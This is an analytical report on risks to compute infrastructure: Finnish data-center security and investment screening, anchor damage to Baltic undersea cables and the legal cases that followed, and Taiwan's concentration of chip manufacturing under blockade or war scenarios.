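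Supo fears that local officials think more about revenue than security. A new data center can bring a small town jobs and taxes, while any harm from espionage falls mostly on people elsewhere. MikseiMikkeli, the development company of the city where Compute Nordic wants to build, advertises efficient permits for data centers. It encourages developers to meet early with building inspectors, who are not trained to trace the owners of a shell company.

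Kivimäki did not say which projects worried Supo most. Yle singled out Nebius, TikTok and the Canadian cryptocurrency company Bitzero, according to a summary of its report by the Russian news site Monavista. Nebius is an obvious company to ask about because it was Yandex's parent, but it has sold its Russian business, and its past alone is not evidence that Russia influences it.

### The legal gap for leased sites

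Finland's current screening law covers acquisitions. A foreign investor may need approval when its share of a sensitive Finnish company passes 10%, a third or a half. Starting a new business, leasing land or renting finished halls from a developer doesn't involve buying a Finnish company, so the law can miss the arrangement TikTok uses. According to Demokraatti's *Eteläranta varoittaa* (2026), starting a data center in Finland requires practically no security permit.

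Whether the current law applies also depends on where an investor is registered. Except in the defense sector, only investors from outside the EU and EFTA, a trade group that includes Switzerland and Norway, need approval. Green Grid Labs Finland, a subsidiary of the Swiss battery company Riveon, planned a data center in Oulu and applied for a permit to lay a 20-kilovolt cable from a substation to land it owned. The plan fell through after suspicions of Russian ties, according to BeBeez. The screening law would not have covered the project, both because it was a new business and because its parent was Swiss.

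In June 2026 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published a draft law to close some of these gaps. The law firm Dittmar & Indrenius' *Finland's proposed expanded FDI regime* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. Every investor based outside Finland would count as foreign, including those from other EU countries.
2. New businesses in certain fields would need approval in advance. These include data centers with a potential capacity of at least 100 MW if they are to use AI or quantum technology or work in certain other sensitive sectors.
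3. The National Emergency Supply Agency would have 45 days to approve a project. If it could not rule out harm to security or public order, the ministry would examine the project further, with no deadline.
4. Only the full government could refuse. It has never refused an application under the current law.
5. A company that skipped the procedure could face a fine of up to €10 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the ministry could ultimately declare the investment void.

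The government included investors from the whole EU because China and Russia often work through companies registered elsewhere. Supo supports the law, and so does Defense Minister Antti Häkkänen, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Puolustusministeri Häkkänen* (2026), a government press release. Business groups accept its aims but fear that vague definitions and slow decisions will drive investors away. The main employers' group wants it to cover only functions that are truly critical to society. In September the law firm Krogerus (2026) still expected the law to take effect in spring 2027, after many of the current projects have begun.

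The 100 MW threshold is high compared with the average Finnish data center, which uses about 8 MW (285 MW across 35 or so sites). The Oulu project would probably have stayed below the threshold too, since a single 20-kilovolt cable usually carries only 10 to 20 MW. A small data center is enough for espionage, because a hacker needs only a few servers. A high threshold makes more sense for the other worries on Supo's list, since evading chip controls on a large scale or heating a town takes a lot of power.

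Developers could also try to stay under the limit by splitting a project in two. Dittmar & Indrenius mention a rule that adds up an investor's smaller energy projects, but no such rule for data centers. A Finnish developer, which would not be a foreign investor, could also build a 150 MW data center and rent it to a foreign company. To close the gap that Supo described, the final law would have to treat a large lease as an investment or make owners report who their tenants are.

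Finland's national data center roadmap proposes that data centers register with a Finnish authority, according to *Roadmap for Finnish data centres*, a summary by the state land agency Metsähallitus. If the register included tenants, Supo, Finland's security and intelligence service, would at least know whom to investigate.

### TikTok as a tenant

The dispute over TikTok began in 2025, when it emerged that the company would be the tenant of the €1 billion data center in Kouvola. According to *Finland wary of building a €1 billion data center for TikTok* (Gelis, 2025), the investors had not been open about this even with the Finnish government, and Yle traced the project to a Chinese data center company with ties to TikTok. Wille Rydman, the minister of economic affairs, said the plan had surprised him. Orpo replied that the defense ministry had approved it and that Finland wanted such investments.

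Critics pointed out that the EU had just fined TikTok €530 million after finding that employees in China had access to European users' data and that some of it had left the EU. Rydman also worried that TikTok might really want the site to use American chips that Chinese companies could not buy in China. He feared the project would strain relations with the United States, on which Finland relies for much of its protection under NATO.

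Jukka Manner, a professor of internet technology at Aalto University, answered that the data center posed no particular risk to Finland, because TikTok would control the data from abroad. He pointed out that outsiders cannot see what happens inside Google's or Meta's data centers either, and that TikTok is legal in Europe. *Digital resilience beyond data localisation*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, supports the general point, arguing that governments should make sure that whoever handles data does so responsibly, wherever the data is.

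Manner is right about access to data. An employee in Beijing with the right password could open a file in Kouvola in well under a second. Hosting the servers does not let Finnish officials read TikTok's files, and Russian spies 70 km away would have to break in over the internet like spies anywhere else. European users are therefore protected by TikTok's access controls and the regulators who check them, and moving the servers to Finland changes little. Blocking the data center would not have kept European data from China, because TikTok could have stored it in another country with the same controls.

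Manner's reply does not answer the objection about chips, because a data center's location can determine which chips its tenant can use. At 100 kW per rack, 150 MW could supply up to 1,500 racks, or 108,000 AI chips. TikTok would need far fewer to store videos, so an inspector could learn a good deal about the equipment's purpose by looking at it. The November 2026 American rules on remote use also address this risk. Finland would still have to track what the tenant installed, since Washington would probably blame Finland for a leak.

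Distance from the border matters even less for this dispute than for Supo's other worries, because a Chinese tenant would pose the same problems in Vaasa or Lisbon. A TikTok data center may even be less likely to be attacked by Russia than a Google one. Iran singled out American companies in the Gulf, and Russia might do the same in a war with NATO, but it would have some reason to spare equipment used by a company from China, its most important partner. This protection would be unreliable, because a missile aimed at a nearby substation would cut power to both.

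Despite the dispute, TikTok announced its second €1 billion data center, in Lahti, in April 2026. Finland can still cut off the servers' electricity because they are on its territory. That would not bring back data that had already left, but it would let Finland act if it found that the tenant was using the site to spy or to get around chip controls. Cutting the power becomes a harder decision as the data center heats more homes.

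## Damage to cables in the Baltic Sea

Data centers in Finland and the Baltic states send much of their foreign traffic through cables on the Baltic seabed. In five incidents between October 2023 and December 2025, ships dragging their anchors damaged about a dozen cables and a gas pipeline. Swedish prosecutors called one of these an accident, and a Finnish court called another deliberate. Nobody has shown that Russia ordered any of them.

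### What runs under the Baltic

Finland's only useful overland data links are in the far north, where it borders Sweden and Norway. Its other routes to the rest of Europe are under the sea. Several short cables cross the Gulf of Finland to Estonia, others run to Sweden, and one, C-Lion1, runs 1,173 km from Helsinki to Rostock in Germany. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania can also send data overland through Poland.

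Damage to power cables affects data centers less directly, because they take electricity from the national grid, which has many sources. Estlink 1 and Estlink 2 can together carry about 1,016 megawatts between Finland and Estonia. Estlink 2 provides about 650 megawatts of that capacity, so losing it can noticeably raise prices in Estonia's small market. A 20-megawatt data center there uses about 14,400 megawatt-hours a month, so a price rise of €10 per megawatt-hour would cost its owner about €144,000 more each month, but the servers would keep running.

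Accidents often damage undersea cables. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide and attributes roughly three-quarters of them to fishing gear and anchors. Such accidents happen easily in the Baltic because it is crowded with ships and on average only about 55 meters deep, so an anchor that slips loose soon reaches the bottom, as it would not in the middle of the Atlantic.

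When a data cable breaks, the equipment at each end loses the signal, and the network's routers withdraw that route and send traffic another way, usually within seconds or minutes. This works if the other routes have spare capacity and the operator has already arranged to use them. A company that has rented only one link on one cable has to wait for the repair.

Engineers find the break by sending a pulse of light down the fiber and timing its reflection. If the reflection returns after 4 milliseconds, the break is about 400 km away. A repair ship then hauls up the two ends and splices in a new piece. In the Baltic this typically takes one to four weeks, depending on the weather and on whether a ship is free. Power cables are much thicker and harder to join, and repairing one can take months.

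### The incidents since 2023

| Date | Ship and flag | Damage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Newnew Polar Bear*, Hong Kong | Gas pipeline and data cables | Main charge dropped in Hong Kong |
| November 2024 | *Yi Peng 3*, China | Two data cables | No finding on intent |
| December 2024 | *Eagle S*, Cook Islands | Estlink 2 and four data cables | Case sent back for trial in Finland |
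| January 2025 | *Vezhen*, Malta | One data cable | Ship released, no sabotage found |
| December 2025 | *Fitburg*, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Two data cables | Two convictions in Finland, captain plans to appeal |

The *Newnew Polar Bear*, a Chinese container ship, damaged data cables and the Balticconnector gas pipeline, which runs between Finland and Estonia. Finnish investigators found a trail more than 80 km long on the seabed and the ship's anchor near it, but the ship had already left for the Arctic. Internet users noticed little disruption. The damage to the pipeline was more serious, and it returned to service only in April 2024, according to Demokraatti's *Kaasuputkikatkojaksi epäilty kapteeni vapautui syytteistä* (2026). Finland imported liquefied gas by ship in the meantime.

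China said it would prosecute the captain, Wan Wenguo, and Hong Kong held him for trial. On November 18, 2026, prosecutors there dropped the charge of criminal damage because they could not locate key witnesses, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Drops Criminal Charges Against Captain in Baltic Anchor Dragging Case* (2026). Wan admitted two minor offenses, including sailing without proper anchors, and was fined about $500. The damage had cost more than $50 million. His lawyers said he had told the shipping company about the lost anchor, and that the company had ordered him to sail anyway to avoid missing the icebreakers on the Arctic route.

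In November 2024, a data cable linking Lithuania to the Swedish island of Gotland and another cable, C-Lion1, failed less than a day apart. The Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3* crossed both cables around the time they failed. The Lithuanian cable had carried about a third of the country's internet capacity, according to the operator Telia Lietuva, but other routes took over the traffic. RIPE NCC, the body that allocates internet addresses in Europe, regularly measures connections between the countries concerned. Between a fifth and a third of the paths it tested became slower, mostly by 20 milliseconds or less, and it found no increase in lost data. Both cables were working again by the end of the month.

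The *Yi Peng 3* then anchored for a month between Denmark and Sweden, outside their territorial waters. China let officials from the affected countries watch its inspectors work on board, but did not let a Swedish prosecutor lead an investigation. Sweden's accident investigators concluded in April 2025 that they could not tell whether the crew had dropped the anchor on purpose or failed to secure it.

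On December 25, 2024, the tanker *Eagle S* caused the most expensive cable damage of the series. After it cut the Estlink 2 power cable, Finnish officials radioed the ship at 3:20 p.m., and the crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secured. The ship sailed on for more than three hours with its port anchor on the seabed and cut four data cables (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). One of the four, C-Lion1, was working again in under two weeks, but Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months. Its owners, the Finnish and Estonian grid companies, are claiming about €105 million from three of the ship's officers, of which €55.3 million is for repairs and the rest is for lost income.

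A month later the *Vezhen* damaged a cable between Latvia and Gotland. Swedish forces seized the ship, and a prosecutor released it about a week afterward, attributing the damage to bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. The cable repair took about a month.

The *Fitburg*, a cargo ship bound from St. Petersburg to Israel, dragged its anchor chain and the shank of its anchor for about 130 km on December 31, 2025. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the ship crossed nine data and power cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the data cables. One belonged to the Finnish telecom company Elisa, which said rerouting had kept its services running.

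The Helsinki District Court convicted the *Fitburg*'s captain and boatswain in November 2026. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months, and ordered them to jointly pay about €1.9 million in damages. Both deny wrongdoing, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026).

### Accident or sabotage

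The argument for a Russian campaign rests partly on timing. Russia has had more reason to harm Finland and its neighbors since they began arming Ukraine, and four serious incidents in under sixteen months seemed like a lot for one sea. All five ships had called at Russian ports. Several of the incidents involved ships associated with Russia's "shadow fleet", up to 1,000 aging, obscurely owned vessels that carry Russian oil and other goods despite sanctions. Such ships would provide very good cover for a government that wanted to cut cables without starting a war.

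The ships' use of Russian ports is weaker evidence of sabotage than it may seem. The eastern end of the Gulf of Finland is mostly Russian coast, so a large ship that sails along the gulf, across all the cables to Estonia, is quite likely to be travelling to or from Russia. The *Vezhen* had also left from a Russian port. The involvement of the shadow fleet is consistent with either sabotage or an accident, because old ships with cheap crews and worn equipment are the most likely to lose an anchor by accident. The *Newnew Polar Bear* also seems to have damaged a Russian cable between St. Petersburg and Kaliningrad on the same voyage.

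Officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told Martin that their governments were increasingly confident the breaks were accidents and the Kremlin had not directed them. These officials see intelligence that the public does not, but they may also prefer an explanation that does not oblige them to retaliate.

The crews' behavior is harder to reconcile with an accident. A dragging anchor slows and shakes a ship, and a competent officer should notice within minutes. The *Eagle S* crew also gave false information. But a crew that cut a cable by accident has reasons to lie too, and a crew incompetent enough to lose an anchor may also miss the signs.

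The *Fitburg* verdict is the best evidence of intent so far. The court found that the anchor was up when the ship left St. Petersburg, that its locking mechanism worked, and that somebody lowered it before the ship left Russian waters. The drag mark ran back to the edge of those waters. The ship kept dragging the anchor for about two hours after Finnish officials first made contact. The judges concluded that the captain had accepted this and the boatswain had taken part in it. They also concluded that the purpose was to do Finnish society as much harm as possible, and that only chance had kept the damage small.

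But the prosecution did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain had helped to lower it. The court inferred that both must have known. The Maritime Executive's *Finland Jails Captain and Boatswain for “Intentional” Anchor Dragging* (2026) points out that the court did not consider who, if anyone, had directed them. A higher court may interpret the evidence differently.

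Sabotage is difficult to prove because a careless crew and a hostile one leave the same trail on the seabed. Investigators have to establish what people on board knew and who had spoken to them, and the evidence may be in the ship's voyage recorder, on a phone, or in an office in Russia or China. If they board a month late, or only by invitation, they may never get it. Linking a guilty crew to a government requires further evidence, which may not exist, since an intelligence officer could pay a captain in cash and leave no record.

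Based on the evidence available by December 2026, recklessness explains most of the incidents about as well as sabotage does, and it explains the *Vezhen* incident better. The *Fitburg* incident was probably deliberate. Even one or two deliberate cases among several accidents would suit Russia, because each new accident would then look like an attack.

### What a coastal state may do outside its waters

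The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state full sovereignty over its territorial sea, which usually extends 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. Beyond that is the exclusive economic zone, where the state controls fishing and minerals but foreign ships may sail freely. The Gulf of Finland is so narrow that Finland and Estonia could have claimed all of it as territorial sea, but in the 1990s they agreed to leave a corridor down the middle. Ships to and from St. Petersburg use this corridor, which passes over the cables.

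In the corridor, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. Foreign warships may board it on only a few grounds, such as piracy or having no nationality, and damage to cables is not one of them. Article 113 of the convention requires each state to punish its own ships and people for breaking cables deliberately or through culpable negligence. But a flag state that earns fees from thousands of ships that never visit it has little incentive to do so.

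Finland was able to board the *Eagle S* by persuading the crew to sail into Finnish territorial waters, where armed units took control of the ship. In October 2025, however, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the criminal case. It accepted that the alleged crimes had taken effect in Finland, but decided that dragging an anchor over cables was an "incident of navigation" under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. After such an incident, only the flag state or the home country of the accused may prosecute. That left the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, and Georgia and India, the home countries of the accused. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, called the result "completely unreasonable", because a ship with an indifferent flag state could go on breaking cables.

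The prosecutor and the two grid companies appealed, and on August 27, 2026, the Helsinki Court of Appeal mostly reversed the decision. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that it took the question in two steps:

1. The damage had its effects in Finland, so under Finnish law the offense took place there as well as on the ship. Both courts agreed on this.
2. The convention did not prevent a trial, because the main events were not an incident of navigation.

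The second step of the appeal court's reasoning depended on the radio call. The court accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident, and that the crew could not have been prosecuted in Finland for that alone. But it no longer considered the event an accident once the crew, after the call, said the anchors were secured and sailed on.

Estlink 2, by far the most expensive cable, broke before the call, in the part of the voyage that most resembles an accident. Under the ruling, Finland might still be unable to try a captain who cuts one important cable and then stops at once. The ruling also gives coastal authorities a reason to radio a suspect ship immediately, since what the crew does next may decide whether Finland can try them.

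The *Fitburg* court found that it had jurisdiction because the crimes were deliberate and their consequences appeared in Finland. Neither case is settled. Finland's Supreme Court received a request in October for permission to appeal the *Eagle S* ruling, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026). The three officers have left the country. If the Supreme Court reads Article 97 as the district court did in the *Eagle S* case, the *Fitburg* convictions could also be overturned.

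In *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (2026), Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, contrasts the Helsinki verdict with the collapse of the Hong Kong case and concludes that affected countries have to act for themselves. The two cases support this, at least where the affected country can still reach the ship. But the rule Mok criticizes also protects Finnish and Estonian ships. If any country could seize a foreign ship outside its waters by alleging cable damage, Russia could seize theirs in the same corridor.

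### Baltic Sentry

NATO announced its Baltic Sentry patrols on January 14, 2025, at a meeting of its Baltic members in Helsinki. It uses frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones to monitor the shipping lanes, and shares the information with national coast guards. A separate system run by a British-led group of ten northern European countries uses AI to flag ships that behave oddly near cables, such as by slowing suddenly, which can mean that a ship is dragging something. Finland has also practiced boarding ships, most recently in September 2026.

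The patrols have no special legal powers. A NATO frigate in the corridor may follow a tanker, photograph it and radio it, but like a Finnish patrol boat, it generally needs the flag state's consent to board.

NATO's Baltic Sentry patrols may not explain the long gap between cable incidents in 2025, because a longer gap occurred before the patrols began. The *Vezhen* damaged a cable twelve days after they started, and no other ship is known to have cut a Baltic cable until the *Fitburg* did eleven months later. The earlier gap, between the *Newnew Polar Bear* and *Yi Peng 3* incidents, lasted thirteen months.

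The first four incidents came an average of 159 days apart. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, the chance of going 339 days without one would be e^(−339/159), or about 12%. The long gap is therefore weak evidence that something had changed, especially since three gaps are a poor basis for estimating the average. The calculation also cannot separate the effect of the patrols from that of better weather, or of captains checking their anchors after reading about the *Eagle S*.

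The patrols' deterrent effect is also questionable. European officials told Martin that the earlier breaks were accidents, in which case NATO had no campaign to deter. And the patrols did not deter the *Fitburg*'s crew if they acted on purpose, as the court found.

The evidence for faster responses is better. Finland identified the *Newnew Polar Bear* only after it had left, but it stopped the *Eagle S* and the *Fitburg* on the day the cables were damaged. The appeal court found that the *Eagle S* would have cut more cables if the Finnish authorities had not intervened. Baltic Sentry did not yet exist, so the credit belongs mainly to the Finnish coast guard and police. The cable operator's report led officials to the *Fitburg* quickly, though the ship dragged its anchor for two more hours. If the prison sentences are upheld on appeal, they may deter other crews more than naval patrols do.

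### What a break does to a data center with several routes

Cutting a cable leaves servers and their data intact. If a Finnish data center loses every link abroad, customers in Finland can still use its services unless those services depend on computers in other countries.

Where a data center's cables run matters more than how many it has. Suppose a data center near Helsinki has five equal links: two to Estonia, one direct to Germany, one under the sea to Sweden and one overland to Sweden. A ship dragging its anchor through the Gulf of Finland could cut the Estonian and German links in an afternoon, as the *Eagle S* nearly did. The two Swedish links would then have to carry all the traffic, so the operator could normally fill each of the five links to only 40% of its capacity. If the overland link had to be enough by itself, the limit would be 20%. This much spare capacity is expensive for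 a small hosting company but not for Google.

Even if the remaining cables have enough capacity, losing a short route still affects some computing work. Synchronous replication between Helsinki and Tallinn may slow down because each change then has to go through Sweden. Training one AI model across sites in different countries would be affected more, but people using a finished model would hardly notice.

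Repair keeps these losses small. If an attacker cuts one cable a month and each repair takes ten days, at most one cable is down at a time. In a war, repair crews might not risk sailing, and an attacker working at the same rate would cut all four undersea links in four months. A Finnish data center would then depend on the overland route through Sweden, which anchors cannot damage, while Taiwan, as an island, has no overland route.

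## Taiwan's chip factories and the supply of compute

Most of the world's newest chips come from factories on the western side of Taiwan. China, which claims the island, is across a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest. Data centers therefore depend on factories near China even when they are built far from any rival state.

China is Taiwan's main military threat. In a 2024 survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, 83.4% of respondents thought the threat had grown in recent years, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Taiwan looks mainly to the United States for protection. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty obligation to defend it, and avoids saying whether it would fight, a policy known as "strategic ambiguity". Bloomberg Economics does not think war is imminent but sees the risk rising as China's forces get stronger and its government less patient.

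### From design to server

Nvidia and its competitors design AI chips but have a foundry make them, nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds the chips in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, then other machines etch the pattern and add material. A wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory, or "fab".

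An AI processor also needs very fast memory close by, most of which comes from South Korea. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base, so data travels only millimeters between them. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is called CoWoS. Other companies then put the packaged chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers.

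| Step | Main companies | Main locations | Concentrated in Taiwan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | No |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan | No |
| Making the processor | TSMC | Taiwan, with some in Arizona | Yes |
| Making the memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea | No |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Yes |
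| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Partly |

TSMC has packaging plants in six parts of Taiwan, and its CoWoS orders extend into 2027, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. One of the newest plants is in Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the town's sugarcane fields are becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

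In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made in Arizona. Those chips still needed packaging in Taiwan, so a war over the island could have delayed even chips made in the United States.

### How large Taiwan's share is

Published figures for Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking range from about 30% to 75% because they measure different things. The highest are for TSMC's share of foundry revenue. That share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, as reported by Focus Taiwan. Counterpoint Research puts it at 75% for the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 6.4%. But Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's 2026 share to be only 44% in a broader market that includes companies making their own chips.

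Revenue overstates Taiwan's share of physical production, because TSMC charges much more for its newest chips and has plants abroad. Bloomberg Economics instead measured factory capacity and found that in 2024 Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (which do calculations rather than store data) and 31% for less advanced ones. Its share of AI processors is higher than 62%, because much of the advanced capacity elsewhere makes processors for phones and personal computers.

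Intel and Samsung are not far behind TSMC in technology. Both had products based on 2-nanometer processes on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). ("2-nanometer" is the name of a generation and does not measure any part of the chip, and smaller numbers are newer.) But they lack enough spare capacity to replace TSMC, and Samsung also needs to raise its yield, the share of chips that work.

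A customer cannot switch foundries without having engineers adapt its chip design to the new foundry's process. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) contrasts chips with oil and gas, which are easier to stockpile and to buy from another supplier.

### Blockade

In a blockade, chips could stop reaching customers while the fabs were still running. Most advanced chips leave Taiwan by air, so closing the airspace would stop deliveries the same day. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks elsewhere to run out within weeks. TSMC could keep making chips until it ran short of power or imported chemicals, and ship the backlog if the blockade ended quickly. If the fabs had stood idle during the blockade, exports could take months to restart.

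China could also choose a "quarantine", in which its coast guard stops and inspects ships in the name of Chinese customs law. At the event recorded in *Report Launch* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), retired American admiral Scott Swift explained that a blockade is an act of war, while China could present a quarantine as policing its own territory. China might turn back gas tankers but let planes carrying chips leave. Other countries would lose little at first and have less reason to intervene, while Taiwan's power stations ran low on fuel.

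Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy. It generates almost half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas and another 30% from coal, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank (FDD, 2025). CSIS ran 26 wargames of a blockade, each covering up to 20 weeks. It found that gas ran out in about 10 days and, without new supplies, coal lasted seven weeks and oil 20 (quoted in The Strategist). In the presentation at the launch, coal ran out slightly later, in week nine, when electricity production fell to 20% of normal. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking (Defense News, 2025).

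Between day 10 and week nine, chip output would depend on how Taiwan rationed electricity. TSMC uses roughly 9% of the island's normal supply. Once gas ran out, about half of that supply would remain, and keeping every fab running would take 18% of it. If supply fell to 20% of normal, the fabs would need 45% of what remained, leaving less for hospitals and water pumps.

Some experts dispute these timetables. Domino Theory, a Taiwanese news site, quotes an opposition adviser who thinks Taiwan could not survive a month and another expert who thinks its reserves would last at least 40 days. Preparation also makes a large difference in CSIS's model, where bigger fuel stocks and other measures kept electricity at about 80% of normal in week eight, even with no imports.

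Outside help could restore Taiwan's electricity supply, but with heavy losses. In one war game, American and Taiwanese convoys ran the blockade from Japan. Electricity production fell to 35% of normal and recovered fully by week 20, but the two sides lost thousands of people between them, and more than a hundred merchant ships sank. In the worst game that Defense News describes, China bombed the power grid and Taiwan could meet only 24% of electricity demand. These games can help identify weak points, but they provide little evidence of how likely a blockade is.

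### Bombardment

Bombing would stop chip production at once. China has thousands of missiles within range of Taiwan, and Bloomberg Economics thinks they might damage the fabs even if China tried to spare them, because many military targets are close to industrial centers. Even a near miss could stop production, since fabs depend on filtered air and precisely aligned machines. TSMC had most of its machines running again within a day of a strong earthquake in April 2024, but its buildings had survived, which they might not do in a bombing.

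Customers would have the same few weeks of stock as in a blockade, but the shortage would last much longer. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 and expects volume production there in the second half of 2027, so a finished building still needs about two years of work. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced fabs need, and it makes about 50 a year. Replacing a hundred would take its entire output for two years, and Samsung and Intel would be trying to buy them too.

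### Loss of power or engineers

China could stop a fab without hitting it by cutting its power. A power cut of less than a second can ruin wafers, and backup generators mainly protect safety systems and sensitive equipment. Taiwan's three main gas terminals and the Taichung coal port are clustered on the west coast within range of Chinese missiles, according to the FDD memo as reported by Fox News. China could also attack the grid with missiles or malware. Matthew Cancian, one of the CSIS authors, compared this with Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid, but pointed out that Ukraine, unlike Taiwan, can bring in supplies by land from Poland and Romania.

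In a short power outage, TSMC loses only the wafers in process and some days to recalibration. But if China destroyed large transformers, the fabs might have to wait months for replacements. CSIS therefore recommends stockpiling spare transformers and turbines, which would be cheap compared with a fab.

Stockpiles would not prevent a shortage of engineers. Bloomberg Economics suggests engineers may be reluctant to work under siege. Some of those who maintain the machines work for American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, which would probably evacuate their staff. Output would then shrink over days or weeks as machines broke down. Losing engineers in Taiwan could also hurt factories abroad, because TSMC does most of its research there. When its first Arizona factory fell behind schedule in 2023, TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help install the equipment.

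### What the loss estimates assume

Bloomberg Economics has modeled the economic losses from both a war over Taiwan and a blockade. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group, estimates a much smaller global loss from a blockade than Bloomberg does, but a much larger loss for Taiwan.

| Estimate | World loss in the first year | Taiwan's loss | Main assumptions or features |
|---|---|---|---|
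| Bloomberg Economics, war between the US and China | 9.6% of GDP, or $10.6 trillion | 40% | Fighting lasts a year; US–China trade stops; China also withholds its own chips |
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | 5.3% of GDP | 12.5% | Blockade lasts a year; no chips leave Taiwan; the US and China impose 50% tariffs on each other |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, blockade | 2.8% of output, or $2.7 trillion | Nearly 40% | China and Taiwan together bear $1.6 trillion of the loss |

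Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories using chips cut their output in line with the chip shortage. A car cannot be finished if it is missing even one cheap chip. In the blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics falls by 60% and output of cars and home appliances by 30%. In the war scenario, production of these goods outside China falls by 75% and 65% respectively, because fighting and export bans also disrupt chipmaking elsewhere.

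Assuming a full year probably makes the losses too high. Bloomberg Economics chose a year for simplicity and expects a blockade to end much sooner, while a few months seems plausible for a war. But the loss in a war would exceed 15% if every industry that depends on chips came to a halt. The two blockade estimates are also far apart, so they are better for comparing scenarios than for budgeting.

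None of these figures directly measures the loss of compute. Data centers outside the war zone would keep running on the chips they had, but could not expand. Suppose the world's AI compute normally doubles in a year, from 100 units to 200, and Taiwan supplies nine-tenths of the new chips. Without Taiwan's chips, the total would reach only 110 units, 45% less than planned. Companies that had already filled their data centers would have an advantage over those still waiting for deliveries. Chips lost in a Gulf data center would be very hard to replace.

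### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The argument is that China will not attack Taiwan because Chinese industry needs Taiwanese chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because American technology companies need them too.

The estimates give some support to the claim about China. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, China's economy shrinks by 8.9%, compared with 3.2% for the United States, mainly because of the chip shortage. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would shrink China's economy by about 7%. Losses of this size would lead a Chinese leader who valued growth above all to leave Taiwan alone.

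China's leaders may not be making that calculation. Every leader since Mao has made unification a central goal, and Bloomberg Economics thinks they might invade despite the cost if Taiwan seemed about to declare independence. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though European countries were its best gas customers. The silicon shield would probably do more to deter an opportunistic attack than one Beijing thought it could not avoid.

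American export controls also weaken the shield by keeping China from buying TSMC's best AI chips, so China has less to lose if TSMC's production stops. China still depends on Taiwan for some AI chips. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Nvidia H200s Washington has cleared for Chinese buyers are assembled in Taiwan. But SMIC, China's largest foundry, had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and China will have less reason to protect TSMC as Chinese foundries improve.

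The claim about the United States is weaker. In the Bloomberg Economics scenarios, the American economy shrinks by 3.2% in a blockade and 6.6% in a war with China, so on economic grounds alone the United States would do better to stay out of a blockade than to fight over it. It has other reasons to fight, such as its credibility with Japan and South Korea. But its need for Taiwan's chips does not mean it would go to war for them, and it can also respond by building fabs at home.

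In Snyder's terms, Taiwan's main fear is abandonment, and President Trump's statements have not helped. In May 2026, with $11 billion in weapons for Taiwan on hold, he said the last thing the United States needed was "a war that's 9,500 miles away", Shalev reports.

In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, a US Army journal, that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that China would gain less by winning. The plan is unattractive for Taiwan, whose people would have to live with the result, and it may be unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate the factories, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

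### Where TSMC builds its newest factories

Taiwan's allies want advanced chip factories outside the range of Chinese missiles. Taiwan's government accepts some factories abroad but wants to keep the newest technology at home, partly for the jobs and partly for the "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan is thought to gain from other countries' dependence on its chips. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described a rule that would limit TSMC's overseas factories to processes at least two generations behind its newest. In early 2026 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun publicly said that an American goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States was impossible.

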